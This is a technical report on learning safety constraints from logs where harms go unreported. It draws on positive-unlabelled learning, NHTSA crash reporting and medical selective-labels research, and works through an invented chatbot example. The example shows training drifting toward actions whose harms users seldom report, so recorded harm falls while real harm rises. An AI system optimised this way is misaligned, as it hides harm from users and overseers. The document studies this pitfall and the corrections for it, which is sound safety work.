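# Learning safety constraints when harms are missing from the logs

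## How safety constraints are learned from logs, and how harms go missing

Offline learning trains a decision-making system on a log, a fixed record of past situations and actions, without letting the system act in the world while it learns. Engineers use it where trial and error would be dangerous or costly, as in driving, where a system could cause collisions while learning. Safe offline learning also requires the system to keep the harm it causes below a level that people set in advance, while doing its task as well as it can within that limit.

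Learning a safety constraint requires a record of which past actions caused harm. Most methods assume that the log shows this for every entry, but logs of real use rarely do. People overlook harms, blame something else for them or see no point in complaining, so an action with no harm report may still have caused harm. Researchers have dealt with similar gaps in machine learning from partly labelled data and in drug safety monitoring, where they have measured how many side effects are never reported to the authorities.

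### The constrained decision problem

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some situation s and takes an action a. The action brings a reward, which measures progress at the task, and a cost, which measures harm and is often just 1 for harmful and 0 for not. The rule by which the system chooses actions is its policy, written π. Over a whole episode τ, such as one drive or one conversation, the rewards add up to R(τ) and the costs to C(τ). The problem is then to

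maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ d,

where E is the average over the episodes that π would produce and d is the budget. If a harmful conversation costs 1 and a harmless one 0, a budget of d = 0.01 allows one harmful conversation in a hundred. The limit applies to the average, so it does not rule out any particular bad episode. Some researchers set the budget to zero for that reason.

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to solve the problem. The method maximises E[R(τ) − λC(τ)], where λ sets how heavily cost is penalised. Training raises λ while the measured cost exceeds the limit d and lowers it otherwise. A harm that is missing from the cost column adds nothing to the measured cost, so the policy is not penalised for it.

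A policy learned from a fixed log may favour actions that the log seldom or never contains, and estimates of reward and cost are unreliable for those actions. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) therefore include the condition D(π‖π_β) ≤ ε in their statement of the offline problem, where π_β is the policy that produced the log and D measures how far the new policy π departs from it. The condition keeps the estimates reliable, but it also makes the new policy behave much like the old one, whose behaviour may include harms that nobody recorded.

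### Where the cost labels come from

In research benchmarks, the cost column is complete. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) released DSRL, a widely used collection of more than 75,000 recorded episodes from 38 simulated robot control and driving tasks. Every dataset in it records costs. This is easy in a simulator, because its designers write the rule for what counts as harm and a program applies the rule to each step. In the highway simulation that Gelo and colleagues used, for instance, the program marks a step as unsafe when the car comes within 0.2 units of another vehicle.

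Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, object that existing methods need a cost for every step, even though writing down the cost function is the hard part. Their method needs only comparisons of which of two short clips is safer and 200 yes-or-no judgments on whether an episode went over budget. The judge in their experiments, however, is the benchmark's own cost function. They chose it to study the algorithm separately from labelling errors, so their results do not cover a judge who misses harms.

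Outside the laboratory, labels come from other sources. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, give vehicle accidents and toxic content reported by chatbot users as examples of harmful episodes that accumulate without any special effort to collect them. Gelo and colleagues consider a safety monitor, human or automatic, that halts an episode at the first violation. The halt marks when the violation occurred but does not identify which earlier action caused it, so their method spreads the cost back over the earlier steps. It also treats an episode without a halt as safe. *SafeMIL* instead uses a small set of episodes known to be harmful and a large unlabelled set that may contain more harmful episodes.

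One could also try to infer the constraint from examples of good behaviour instead of harm labels. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) point out in *DexDICE* that many different cost functions fit the same demonstrations. Their alternative needs a separate set of demonstrations known to be safe, which few operators of deployed systems have.

### From a harm to an entry in the log

US crash reporting shows in unusual detail how harms are recorded or missed. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the country's road safety regulator, has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance.

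First, someone has to notice the crash. A car can send crash data to its maker, but only if it has a mobile signal and its antenna survives. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which analyzes crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance system Autopilot, reports that Tesla largely received such data only when a crash set off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device. Airbags deployed in only 18 percent of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021. The investigators also found Autopilot crashes that the cars' data links had never reported to Tesla.

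The crash must next be attributed to the system, and it falls under the order only if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some cars store so little data that the driver's account may be the only evidence that the system was in use, and that the crash can be missing from the data if the driver does not mention the system.

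Most cars with driver assistance are privately owned, so a maker without good data links may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) covers the first 392 reported driver-assistance crashes, and the most common sources of those reports were vehicle data links and customers' complaints or claims.

A report must also meet the criteria for acceptance. For driver assistance, the crash must have killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Many crashes that don't meet these criteria still cause harm that a safety constraint should count. Finally, reports of the same crash must be linked. NHTSA gives them a shared identifier, but it can be wrong or missing if the vehicle's identification number is wrong or missing. A system that learns from driving logs has a similar problem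 when nobody can match a crash report to the driving that preceded the crash.

A single weakness can affect several of these steps. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that limits in Tesla's internal data and labelling prevented the company from identifying crashes uniformly. Investigators believed this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period they examined.

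The arithmetic of such a chain is simple, and its result is easy to underestimate. Suppose a chatbot gives a user a wrong dose for a medicine. The user notices that something is wrong with probability 0.5. Having noticed, the user traces the trouble to the chatbot with probability 0.5, and having traced it, files a report with probability 0.4. If the operator accepts every true report and links it to the right conversation, the harm reaches the log with probability

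0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1.

Each number is a probability given that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying them gives the exact result even if the steps are not independent. No step loses more than 60 percent of the harms that reach it, but together they lose 90 percent. If the operator accepted only 80 percent of true reports and linked 90 percent of those, the share of harms that remains would fall from 0.10 to 0.072.

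### The product identity and positive-unlabelled data

Let x stand for the features of a record: the topic of a conversation, its length, the kind of user, and so on. The harm probability h(x) is the probability that a record with those features involved a harm, whether or not anyone reported it. The reporting probability e(x) is the probability that a harm with those features appears in the log as a harm, which is the product of all the steps just described. A record can carry a harm label in two ways. Either there was a harm and it got through, with probability h(x)e(x), or there was no harm and someone reported one anyway. If there are no false reports, only the first way remains:

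P(recorded harm | x) = h(x) × e(x).

A log gives direct evidence about the left side only, so two topics with the same rate of harm reports can have different rates of harm. Suppose 1 percent of conversations about billing and 1 percent of those about medicine carry a harm report. The billing conversations might be harmful 2 percent of the time, with half the harms reported, and the medical ones 10 percent of the time, with a tenth reported.

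The identity also holds for the log as a whole. Prevalence, p, is the share of records that involved a harm. The reporting rate, ρ, is the share of harms that are reported, which equals the average of e(x) over the harms alone. The share of records with a harm report is then pρ.

Such data are called positive-unlabelled, or PU, data. Some members of one class, the positives, are labelled, and everything else is unlabelled. Here the positives are the harms. Bekker and Davis (2018) survey methods for PU data in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, and call e(x), ρ and p the propensity score, label frequency and class prior. They write that an unlabelled record is either truly negative or a positive that the labelling process did not pick. Most of their examples come from outside AI. Medical records list diagnosed diseases, and many people with diabetes have no diagnosis. In surveys,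 some smokers deny smoking, and one review they cite found that self-reports can understate smoking by up to 47 percent.

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a chatbot operator has a log of 10,000 conversations. Of these, 500 were harmful, and users reported 50 of the 500.

| | Harm report | No report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Harmless | 0 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
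| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

So p = 0.05, ρ = 0.1, and the share of conversations with a report is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The operator sees only the bottom row. Fifty reports could equally come from 100 harmful conversations with a reporting rate of 0.5, or from 5,000 with a rate of 0.01.

The unlabelled records in this example are what remains of a single log after the reported harms are removed. PU data can also come from two separate collections, one of known positives and one drawn at random from the whole population, and much published theory assumes that arrangement. The difference between the two arrangements grows with the share of harms that users report. In the example, 450 of the 9,950 unlabelled conversations are harmful, or 4.5 percent, close to the 5 percent expected in a random sample. Had users reported 450 of the 500 harms, only 0.5 percent of the unlabelled conversations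 would be harmful, but the figure for a random sample would still be 5 percent. *Single-sample versus case-control sampling scheme for Positive Unlabeled data* (2023) shows in simulated data that the two kinds of unlabelled set are almost indistinguishable at a reporting rate of 0.1 and strikingly different at 0.9. Anyone who applies a ready-made PU method to a log should check which arrangement it assumes.

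### Problems that resemble under-reporting

Tests of whether a method tolerates bad labels often use symmetric noise, which flips labels in both directions. Gelo and colleagues, for example, flipped the safety labels of a random 20 percent of episodes. In the 10,000 conversations, that noise would hide 100 of the 500 harms and mark about 1,900 harmless conversations as harmful, raising the apparent prevalence from 5 percent to 23 percent. Under-reporting lowers it to 0.5 percent, so good results under symmetric noise don't show that a method can handle under-reporting. Bekker and Davis classify PU data as one-sided label noise, because positives can be mistaken for negatives but never the reverse.

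DSRL has an optional filter that comes closer to simulating missing reports. Liu and colleagues relabel some high-cost episodes as low-cost, which has the same effect as a missing report. But the filter also raises those episodes' rewards to create tempting outliers, so its results reflect both changes.

The product identity does not hold when some reports are false. If a harmless record receives a harm report with probability f(x), the probability of a recorded harm becomes h(x)e(x) + (1 − h(x))f(x). The second term can matter even when f(x) is tiny, because there are so many harmless records. If 0.5 percent of the 9,500 harmless conversations received a mistaken complaint, there would be about 48 false reports alongside the 50 true ones. Doubtful attributions can be common. In the 2024 Autopilot analysis, NHTSA examined 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was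 in use. It set aside 81 because they were unrelated to the system or it was not fully engaged, and another 131 as indeterminate.

Until it arrives, a late report looks the same as a missing one. Tesla reported a fatal crash of November 28, 2023 to the regulator seven months later, in June 2024, so a system trained on the crash data that spring would have been trained without it. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA described numerous reports that came several months or more after the crash. *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems* (Shepardson, 2025) notes that the rules required these reports within one or five days of the company receiving notice. Delay makes e(x) depend on the age of a record, so the newest part of a log has the most harms still to be reported.

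Sometimes a log has few harms because few occurred. Xue and colleagues study this situation in simulated tasks where the training data contain few or no unsafe steps. Their real-world example is robot data collection in which an outside intervention stops the robot whenever it nears a collision. Better reporting would not show what a violation looks like in that case, because the intervention prevented it. The cost column alone may not distinguish such a log from one in which many harms went unreported.

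Exposure is the amount of use in which a harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or conversations held. When exposure is unknown, the denominator needed to calculate a harm rate is missing. The chatbot operator has all 10,000 conversations, both harmful and harmless, so it can at least calculate that 50 in 10,000 drew a report. A crash database contains only crashes. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so even a complete record of crashes would not give a crash rate.

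## What missing harm reports do to a learned constraint

Modellers usually give a record with no harm report a cost of 0. Bekker and Davis call this the negativity assumption and consider it naive, but it lets people apply standard methods for fully labelled data. In medicine, for example, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that many models for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, take their labels from laboratory tests, so an untested patient counts as free of sepsis. Modellers include untested patients because a model trained only on tested ones might be valid only for the small fraction of patients whom doctors choose to test.

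### What the fitted cost converges to

Suppose an engineer trains a cost model f(x) to predict the label of a record with features x, with every unreported record set to 0. Among the records with those features, a share q(x) carries the label 1 and the rest carry 0. The average squared error at x is then

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f²,

and its slope in f is 2(f − q), so the error is smallest at f = q. Log loss, the other common choice, has its minimum at the same point. If there are no false reports, the product identity gives q(x) = e(x)h(x). With enough data and a flexible enough model, the fitted cost therefore converges to e(x)h(x), when the quantity that a safety constraint needs is h(x).

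The shortfall in the fitted cost is (1 − e(x))h(x), the probability of a harm that nobody reports. It is never negative, so the fitted cost never overestimates harm, and it is largest where harms are common and reports are rare. In the log of 10,000 chatbot conversations, the average fitted cost is 0.005 rather than the true 0.05 because 450 harms went unreported.

The model in this derivation predicts reports correctly, but it is a mistake to use its output as a probability of harm.

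### A constant reporting rate preserves the ranking but not the budget

Much of the PU literature assumes that every harm has the same reporting probability, an assumption called selected completely at random (SCAR). Under SCAR, e(x) equals ρ everywhere and the fitted cost is ρh(x). This scaling doesn't change the order of the harm probabilities, so a system that only has to choose the less harmful of two actions still chooses correctly.

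A safety budget is a fixed number, though, and it does not shrink along with the costs. The constraint that training enforces is

ρE[C(τ)] ≤ d, which is the same as E[C(τ)] ≤ d/ρ.

At a reporting rate of 0.1, a 1 percent limit on recorded harm permits a real harm rate of 10 percent. The chatbot in the example would pass with recorded harm of 0.5 percent, although its real harm is 5 percent, five times what the operator meant to allow. Because the penalty λ rises only while recorded harm exceeds the limit d, training for higher reward could double the chatbot's real harm before the penalty began to grow.

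An operator who knew ρ could simply train with the limit ρd, here 0.1 percent, but the log alone does not supply ρ.

### Case-dependent reporting can reverse the ranking

Now suppose the reporting probability differs between actions. The chatbot can answer a medical question in two ways. Action A is a short, definite answer. When it is wrong, the user often finds out quickly, for instance from a pharmacist, and complains. Action B is a long, reassuring answer that sometimes persuades a user not to see a doctor. Users who become ill weeks later seldom connect the illness with the conversation.

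| | Real harm, h | Reporting probability, e | Recorded harm, e × h | Unreported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 2% | 0.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Action B | 5% | 0.1 | 0.5% | 4.5% |

Action B is 2.5 times as likely as action A to cause harm, but harm from A is 5 times as likely to be reported, so B appears half as harmful as A in the logs. A system that minimises recorded harm will choose B. In general, a more harmful action B looks safer than A whenever the ratio of reporting probabilities, e_A/e_B, is greater than the ratio of harm probabilities, h_B/h_A.

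Uneven reporting can still preserve the correct order if reporting becomes more likely as harm becomes more likely, because e(x) and h(x) then rise together and their product keeps the same order as h(x). Bekker and Davis describe a version of this condition, the probabilistic gap assumption, and consider it natural in many applications. For example, diseases with few symptoms are harder to diagnose.

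Chang and colleagues studied a related condition by simulating patients from a high-risk and a low-risk group, with doctors who mostly tested only those above some risk threshold. They measured ranking by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. When doctors set the threshold too high for the low-risk group, the two groups' AUCs differed by at most 0.01, even when nearly all of that group's cases went undetected. The difference grew with the threshold when doctors set it too high for the high-risk group instead.

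Assuming the favourable pattern in a chat log would be risky, because harms do not become easier to notice or trace to the chatbot just because an action causes them often. Detection can also be uneven in hospital records. In a large US hospital dataset, Chang and colleagues found significantly lower testing rates for Black patients than for White patients in seven of nine common tests. They acknowledge that this does not prove doctors tested patients of equal risk at different rates.

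### Optimisation increases the bias

Training uses the cost model to change the system's behaviour, so underestimating harm is a bigger problem than it would be if the behaviour stayed the same. With unreported records set to 0, the method maximises reward minus λe(x)h(x), so a penalty of λ on recorded harm acts as a penalty of only λe(x) on real harm. In the example, the penalty on real harm is λ/2 for A and λ/10 for B, so training moves the policy towards actions whose harms go unreported.

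Making the constraint stricter can then increase harm. Suppose A earns slightly more reward than B, so the policy uses A as often as the limit allows. If it uses B in a fraction b of conversations, recorded harm is 1.0 − 0.5b percent and real harm is 2 + 3b percent.

| Limit on recorded harm | Share of B | Real harm | Share of harms reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75% | 50% | 3.5% | 21% |
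| 0.5% | 100% | 5.0% | 10% |

An operator who halves the limit out of caution more than doubles the real harm. This could not happen with complete reporting, because B would score worse than A at every value of λ.

The last column shows that the d/ρ rule can fail if ρ was measured under a different policy. The policy affects which harms occur, and the reporting rate depends on those harms. An operator who measured ρ = 0.5 while the system used A, and then limited recorded harm to 0.5 percent, would expect real harm of at most 1 percent, but the new policy would cause 5 percent.

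### One round of retraining

Suppose the first version of the chatbot almost always uses A, and uses B just often enough for the log to cover both. About 200 harms occur in 10,000 conversations with A, and users report 100 of them. The operator retrains the system on this log. B has half the recorded harm of A, so the new version uses B.

In the next 10,000 conversations there are 500 harms, and users report 50 of them. Real harm has risen from 2 to 5 percent, and unreported harm from 1.0 to 4.5 percent. Recorded harm has fallen from 1.0 to 0.5 percent, so the update looks like a success to anyone tracking only complaints.

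The second log is also a worse basis for training than the first. It contains 450 harmful conversations that count as safe, and nearly all of its data concern B. A condition that keeps the new policy close to the old one would have slowed the move away from A in the first round, but in the second it holds the policy near B.

The reporting probabilities have been fixed so far, but Chang and colleagues describe a feedback loop that lowers them. Doctors test one group of patients too little, a model trained on the results underestimates that group's risk, and doctors who follow the model test the group even less. Their simulations cover a single round of training, so they support the first steps, but the last is still a prediction. A chatbot operator could create the same loop by sending human reviewers only to conversations that the cost model rates as risky. If less review lowered the reporting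 probability for B from 0.1 to 0.05, recorded harm would halve again, to 0.25 percent, with no change in real harm.

### Why testing on the same log does not help

The standard check on a trained model is to compare its predictions with the labels in data set aside from training, but harm reports are missing from those labels too. The cost model predicts that 0.5 percent of conversations with B will have a harm report, and about 0.5 percent do, so the model passes the check.

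The same labels fit many combinations of harm and reporting, so no test on the same records can tell these combinations apart without outside information. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the same point about diagnoses, where observational data alone cannot separate a biased label from a real difference between groups. It suggests running dedicated experiments, cross-checking against other health outcomes, or examining a subset of the records more closely.

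Even if harms are reported at a constant rate, the reports alone can be used to estimate what share of harms a detector finds, but not what share of its flags are correct. Suppose a detector flags 400 of the 10,000 conversations, including 40 of the 50 with reports. Under SCAR the reported harms are a fair sample of all harms, so the detector probably finds about 80 percent of them. Counting the other 360 flagged conversations as safe would make only 10 percent of its flags look correct, but some of those conversations may be unreported harms. If there were really 500 harms, the detector found about 400, and nearly every flag was correct. If there were only 100, it found about 80, and a fifth of its flags were correct.

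Tests on recorded labels can also make the worse of two models look better. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show this for predictions of crime, where the recorded outcome is an arrest. In their simplified model, arrests depend on behaviour and on how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood. Adding neighbourhood as a predictor always improved predictions of arrests, but it made predictions of offending worse where neighbourhood had little to do with behaviour. This is because the same arrest record reflects fewer offences in a heavily policed area.

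They prove that leaving out a feature gives better predictions of the true outcome if, given the other features, its correlations with the recorded and true outcomes have opposite signs, or if it has no correlation with the true outcome. The proof covers estimates that are linear in the added feature. In a chat log, such a feature might be whether the user's version of the app has a visible report button. Including it would improve the prediction of reports but lower the estimated harm for everyone without the button. Someone choosing features by testing on set-aside labels would include it.

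More data does not remove the error either. With 1,000 uses of each action, the operator would expect about ten reports for A and five for B, and chance might occasionally make A look safer. With 100,000 uses of each, the expected counts are 1,000 and 500, and the operator is practically certain to make the wrong choice. Extra records reduce the random error around e(x)h(x) but do not change the gap between e(x)h(x) and h(x).

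### Selective labels

Discarding unlabelled records and training only on those that someone has checked runs into the problem of selective labels, in which earlier human decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if a judge releases that defendant, and judges do not release people at random. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) lists other cases in health care, lending and social media moderation.

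In a harm log, an unreported harm looks the same as a safe record, whereas a detained defendant's record visibly lacks a label. Filling missing outcomes with zeros, as the sepsis modellers do, hides the gap in the same way, because the filled-in zeros look the same as observed ones.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show that models trained only on checked cases can fail badly on unchecked ones. They trained three models to predict, from a heart tracing, which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. The training data came only from patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test. Among tested patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, their AUCs for serious heart events within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing.

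This happens because some heart disease leaves no sign on the tracing. Doctors send a patient with a normal tracing for the test mainly when something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal-looking tracing can therefore be associated with disease, and a model given only the tracing learns that association. Another model learned to predict unstable angina, which can occur with a normal tracing. Among untested patients, 5.7 percent of the tenth with the highest scores from this model had heart events, compared with 34.3 percent of the tenth with the lowest scores.

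Heart events are an imperfect stand-in for disease that doctors missed, and the models learned to predict a different outcome. But the change of outcome alone does not explain the reversal, because models trained on kinds of heart attack that are more visible on the tracing reached AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 on the same patients and events. Schubert and colleagues also reproduced the reversal in a simulation where they calculated the ideal scores from known probabilities instead of fitting a model. Even without sampling error, the AUC among untested patients fell to 0.38 under the most selective testing.

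A chatbot operator would face the same risk if reviewers opened ordinary-looking conversations only after an angry email. Reweighting the reviewed records helps only if the weights account for what prompted the review. In the simulation, weights based on the model's inputs did not prevent the reversal. A useful ranking returned when the weights used the true selection probabilities, which included information the model lacked. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when no such information is missing, because past decisions can leave the true outcome unobserved for certain cases.

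### Hard constraints and expected-cost budgets

Under-reporting affects a hard constraint, such as the zero budget of Xue and colleagues, differently from a budget that allows some harm. If d = 0, then d/ρ is also 0. As long as every kind of harm has some chance of being reported, an action with no recorded harm in an unlimited log causes no harm, even if reporting is very uneven.

Real logs are finite, so under-reporting makes a hard constraint slower to take effect. With complete reporting, 59 uses of action B would give a 95 percent chance of at least one recorded harm. If only a tenth of harms are reported, it takes 598 uses. More data helps with a hard constraint, but with a budget it only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

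If a harm has zero probability of being reported, no amount of log data will reveal it. A hard constraint is then especially dangerous if every useful action carries some risk. It rules out A and B as soon as each has one report, but still allows both harmless actions and actions whose harms never reach the log. Xue and colleagues also point out that when a log contains no violations, existing methods often treat all the data as equally safe. These methods then miss states that are safe at that moment but lead inevitably to a violation, such as a robot moving too fast to stop before an obstacle. If the collision went unreported, the log would not show that those earlier states were dangerous.

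A budget allows some recorded harm, so the size of the estimates matters. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) calls a dataset tempting if the policy behind it earns more reward than the best policy within the budget, which it can do only by exceeding the budget. It calls a dataset conservative if the policy behind it earns less reward and causes less harm than that best policy. Under-reporting can make a tempting dataset look conservative. The chatbot log, with 5 percent real harm and 0.5 percent recorded, could easily be such a case under a 1 percent limit, and a method that treated the labels as accurate would try to increase reward when it should be reducing harm.

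### When filling in zeros is harmless

A well-known result supports filling in missing labels with zeros when the labels are rewards. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) combined a small set of records that had rewards with a large set that didn't, and gave every record in the large set a reward of 0, the lowest possible. This often worked better than training a model to guess the missing rewards. For a simulated hopping robot, 10,000 labelled steps from an expert policy gave a score of 77.1. Adding 990,000 expert steps with their rewards set to 0 raised it to 108.4, close to the 112.3 that the true rewards gave. But when the labelled steps came from a mediocre policy and the unlabelled steps from random behaviour, the score fell from 28.7 to 9.9.

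The result does not apply to costs, because zero is the worst possible reward but the best possible cost. A wrong zero in the reward column makes an action look less attractive than it is, while one in the cost column makes a harmful action look safe, and training then increases its use. The equivalent cautious choice for costs would be to fill every gap with a 1, but that would label all 10,000 conversations in the chatbot log harmful, making the labels useless for training.

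Yu and colleagues also explain why the expert data worked so well. When labelled and unlabelled records have the same distribution, filling in zeros scales all rewards down by the same factor, which doesn't change which policy has the highest reward. Costs under SCAR scale down in the same way, but a constrained problem compares them with a fixed budget d, so the policy's true cost can again reach d/ρ.

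*Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates missing rewards from the labelled records. A harm log provides little information for those estimates because its only confirmed labels are harms.

Recording zero harm when none was reported causes no problem if the records really are safe, as in a simulator that checks every step. It also causes no problem when the system only has to rank actions by harm and the reporting rate is either constant or rises with the probability of harm. If the system must keep harm below a limit, the zeros are tolerable when nearly every harm is reported under both the old and new policies. For example, at a reporting rate of 0.95, a 1 percent limit on reported harm permits about 1.05 percent real harm.

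## Correcting the harm estimate when every harm is equally likely to be reported

Under SCAR, the fitted cost is too low by the constant factor ρ, so dividing by ρ corrects it. For the chatbot log, SCAR would mean that the 50 reported conversations have the same mix of topics, lengths and users as the 450 unreported ones, apart from chance. Weng and Engelhard (2026) found in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* that methods relying on SCAR did much worse in simulated patient data when diagnosis depended on the patient's features.

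### Dividing by the reporting rate

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, derived the standard correction. With a constant reporting rate, the probability of a harm report is q(x) = ρh(x), so

h(x) = q(x)/ρ.

An engineer can estimate q(x) by training an ordinary classifier to tell reported records from unreported ones. Suppose it gives q(x) = 0.02 for some kind of conversation, and ρ is 0.1. Then h(x) = 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. Out of 1,000 such conversations, 200 are harmful and users report 20 of those. That leaves 980 without a report, of which 180 are harmful, so the chance that an unreported conversation of this kind was harmful is 180/980 = 0.184. In general,

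P(harm | x, no report) = (1 − ρ)/ρ × q(x)/(1 − q(x)).

Halving the assumed ρ doubles the estimated harm probability h(x). At ρ = 0.05, the same conversations have h(x) = 0.4, and the chance that an unreported one was harmful rises to 380/980 = 0.388. Because h(x) cannot exceed 1, ρ must be at least the classifier's output, which is 0.02 here.

The division also requires q(x) to be an accurate probability, not just a score that ranks records well. Elkan and Noto point out that logistic regression usually produces accurate probabilities, while decision trees and several other methods need a further step to convert their scores into them.

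The correction can also supply weights for training. Each reported record counts as a harm with weight 1. Each unreported record enters the training data twice, in this example as a harm with weight 0.184 and as a harmless record with weight 0.816. A cost model trained on the weighted data learns h(x) directly. The sum of the harm weights over the whole log estimates the number of harms. For the chatbot, this would be 50 from the reported conversations plus about 450 from the rest.

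Elkan and Noto tested both versions on finding proteins that belonged in a specialised database. They had 2,453 known members and 4,906 records from a general database, 348 of which they had earlier identified by hand as members too. The weighted version had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.942, against 0.947 for a classifier trained on the true labels. Their estimates of ρ were within 0.15 percent of the true value. Conditions were more favourable than in most harm logs, because the true ρ was 0.876 and the classifiers could separate members from non-members almost perfectly.

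### A loss that allows for hidden harms

Another approach corrects the training loss. It needs p instead of ρ, but in a single log each can be calculated from the other, because the share of records with a report is pρ. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) trace this approach to du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*.

Let g be the classifier's score for a record, loss(g, +1) the penalty for that score if the record is harmful, and loss(g, −1) the penalty if it is harmless. With complete labels, the average loss would be

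p E_P[loss(g, +1)] + (1 − p) E_N[loss(g, −1)],

where E_P averages over harms and E_N over harmless records. A harm log has no confirmed harmless records, so nobody can calculate E_N directly. But the whole population, U, is a mixture of the two groups:

E_U[loss(g, −1)] = p E_P[loss(g, −1)] + (1 − p) E_N[loss(g, −1)].

Solving this for the harmless part and substituting it gives the unbiased PU risk:

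p E_P[loss(g, +1)] + E_U[loss(g, −1)] − p E_P[loss(g, −1)].

The term p E_P[loss(g, +1)] penalises missed harms. E_U[loss(g, −1)] is computed as if every record were harmless, so it penalises every flag, including the correct ones. Subtracting p E_P[loss(g, −1)] removes the penalty for the correct flags. SCAR makes the reported harms representative of all harms, so both P averages can be estimated from them.

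Take the detector described earlier, which flags 400 of the 10,000 conversations and 40 of the 50 with reports. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If p is 0.05, the risk is

0.05 × 0.2 + 0.04 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.01.

This is an error rate of 1 percent, from 100 missed harms and no false alarms. If p were 0.01, the formula would give an error rate of 3.4 percent, from 20 missed harms and 320 false alarms.

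### Why flexible models drive the risk below zero

The difference E_U[loss(g, −1)] − p E_P[loss(g, −1)] represents the penalty on harmless records, so its true value cannot be negative, but its estimate from a finite log can be. For example, a large neural network could memorise the 50 reported conversations and flag only those. It would miss none of the reported harms, so the estimated error rate would equal this difference. The first term would be 50/10,000 = 0.005 and the second would be 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, which gives an estimated error rate of −4.5 percent. The real error rate would be 4.5 percent, because the network would miss all 450 unreported harms.

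With a loss that has no upper limit, such as log loss, the estimate has no lower limit, so the network can keep lowering it by giving the memorised conversations more and more extreme scores.

Kiryo and colleagues replace the difference with

max{0, E_U[loss(g, −1)] − p E_P[loss(g, −1)]}.

For the network that memorised the reports, this raises the estimated error only to 0, which is still too low, but it removes the reward for memorising further. The training procedure also takes a step in the reverse direction whenever the difference falls below a set level on a batch of data, which undoes some of the memorising.

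In tests on image, text and numerical datasets with 1,000 labelled positives each, the unbiased version overfitted on all four datasets, and the non-negative version fixed the problem. The non-negative version also beat ordinary training with a limited number of labelled negatives on three of the datasets and matched it on the fourth.

In another test, they gave the non-negative method a value of p up to 20 percent too low or too high. Values that were too low worsened the results more, and on some datasets a slightly high value worked better than the true one. This is encouraging for safety work, where overestimating harm is usually better than underestimating it. But the true p was between 0.4 and 0.5 in these datasets, and an operator who has to guess the prevalence of a rare harm could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

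### One log or two samples

The unbiased risk requires U to be a random sample of all records. The unreported part of a log is not, because the reported records have been removed from it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that many published comparisons ignore this mismatch. They correct it by adding the reported records back when calculating the loss on U. The chatbot calculations above do the same by using all 10,000 conversations.

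This change raised the unbiased method's accuracy from 80.2 to 85.9 percent on one image recognition task and from 66.2 to 77.2 percent on a harder one. Without it, accuracy fell as the number of labelled positives grew, even though more labels should help. The mismatch is small in the chatbot log, but correcting it takes almost no extra work.

When the harms and the unlabelled records are collected separately, the ratio between them can't be used to estimate ρ, because the researcher chose it, for example by gathering 1,000 known harms and 10,000 random conversations. The operator of a single log can calculate p from ρ, but a researcher with separate collections could not do so even if they learned ρ, and would have to estimate p in some other way.

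### Estimating ρ or p from the log alone

Elkan and Noto estimate ρ by averaging q(x) over the reported records. This works if the features identify every harm with certainty, because h(x) is then 1 for each of those records and q(x) equals ρ. Otherwise the estimate is ρ times the average h(x) of the reported harms. If the average h(x) were 0.2 in the chatbot log, the operator would estimate ρ as 0.02 instead of 0.1.

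A less demanding approach needs only one region of the data where every conversation is harmful. For example, a conversation in which the chatbot reveals another customer's card number is harmful whatever the user does next. If the log contains 40 such conversations and users reported 4 of them, ρ is about 0.1. Under SCAR, the same rate applies to the whole log, so p = 0.005/0.1 = 0.05.

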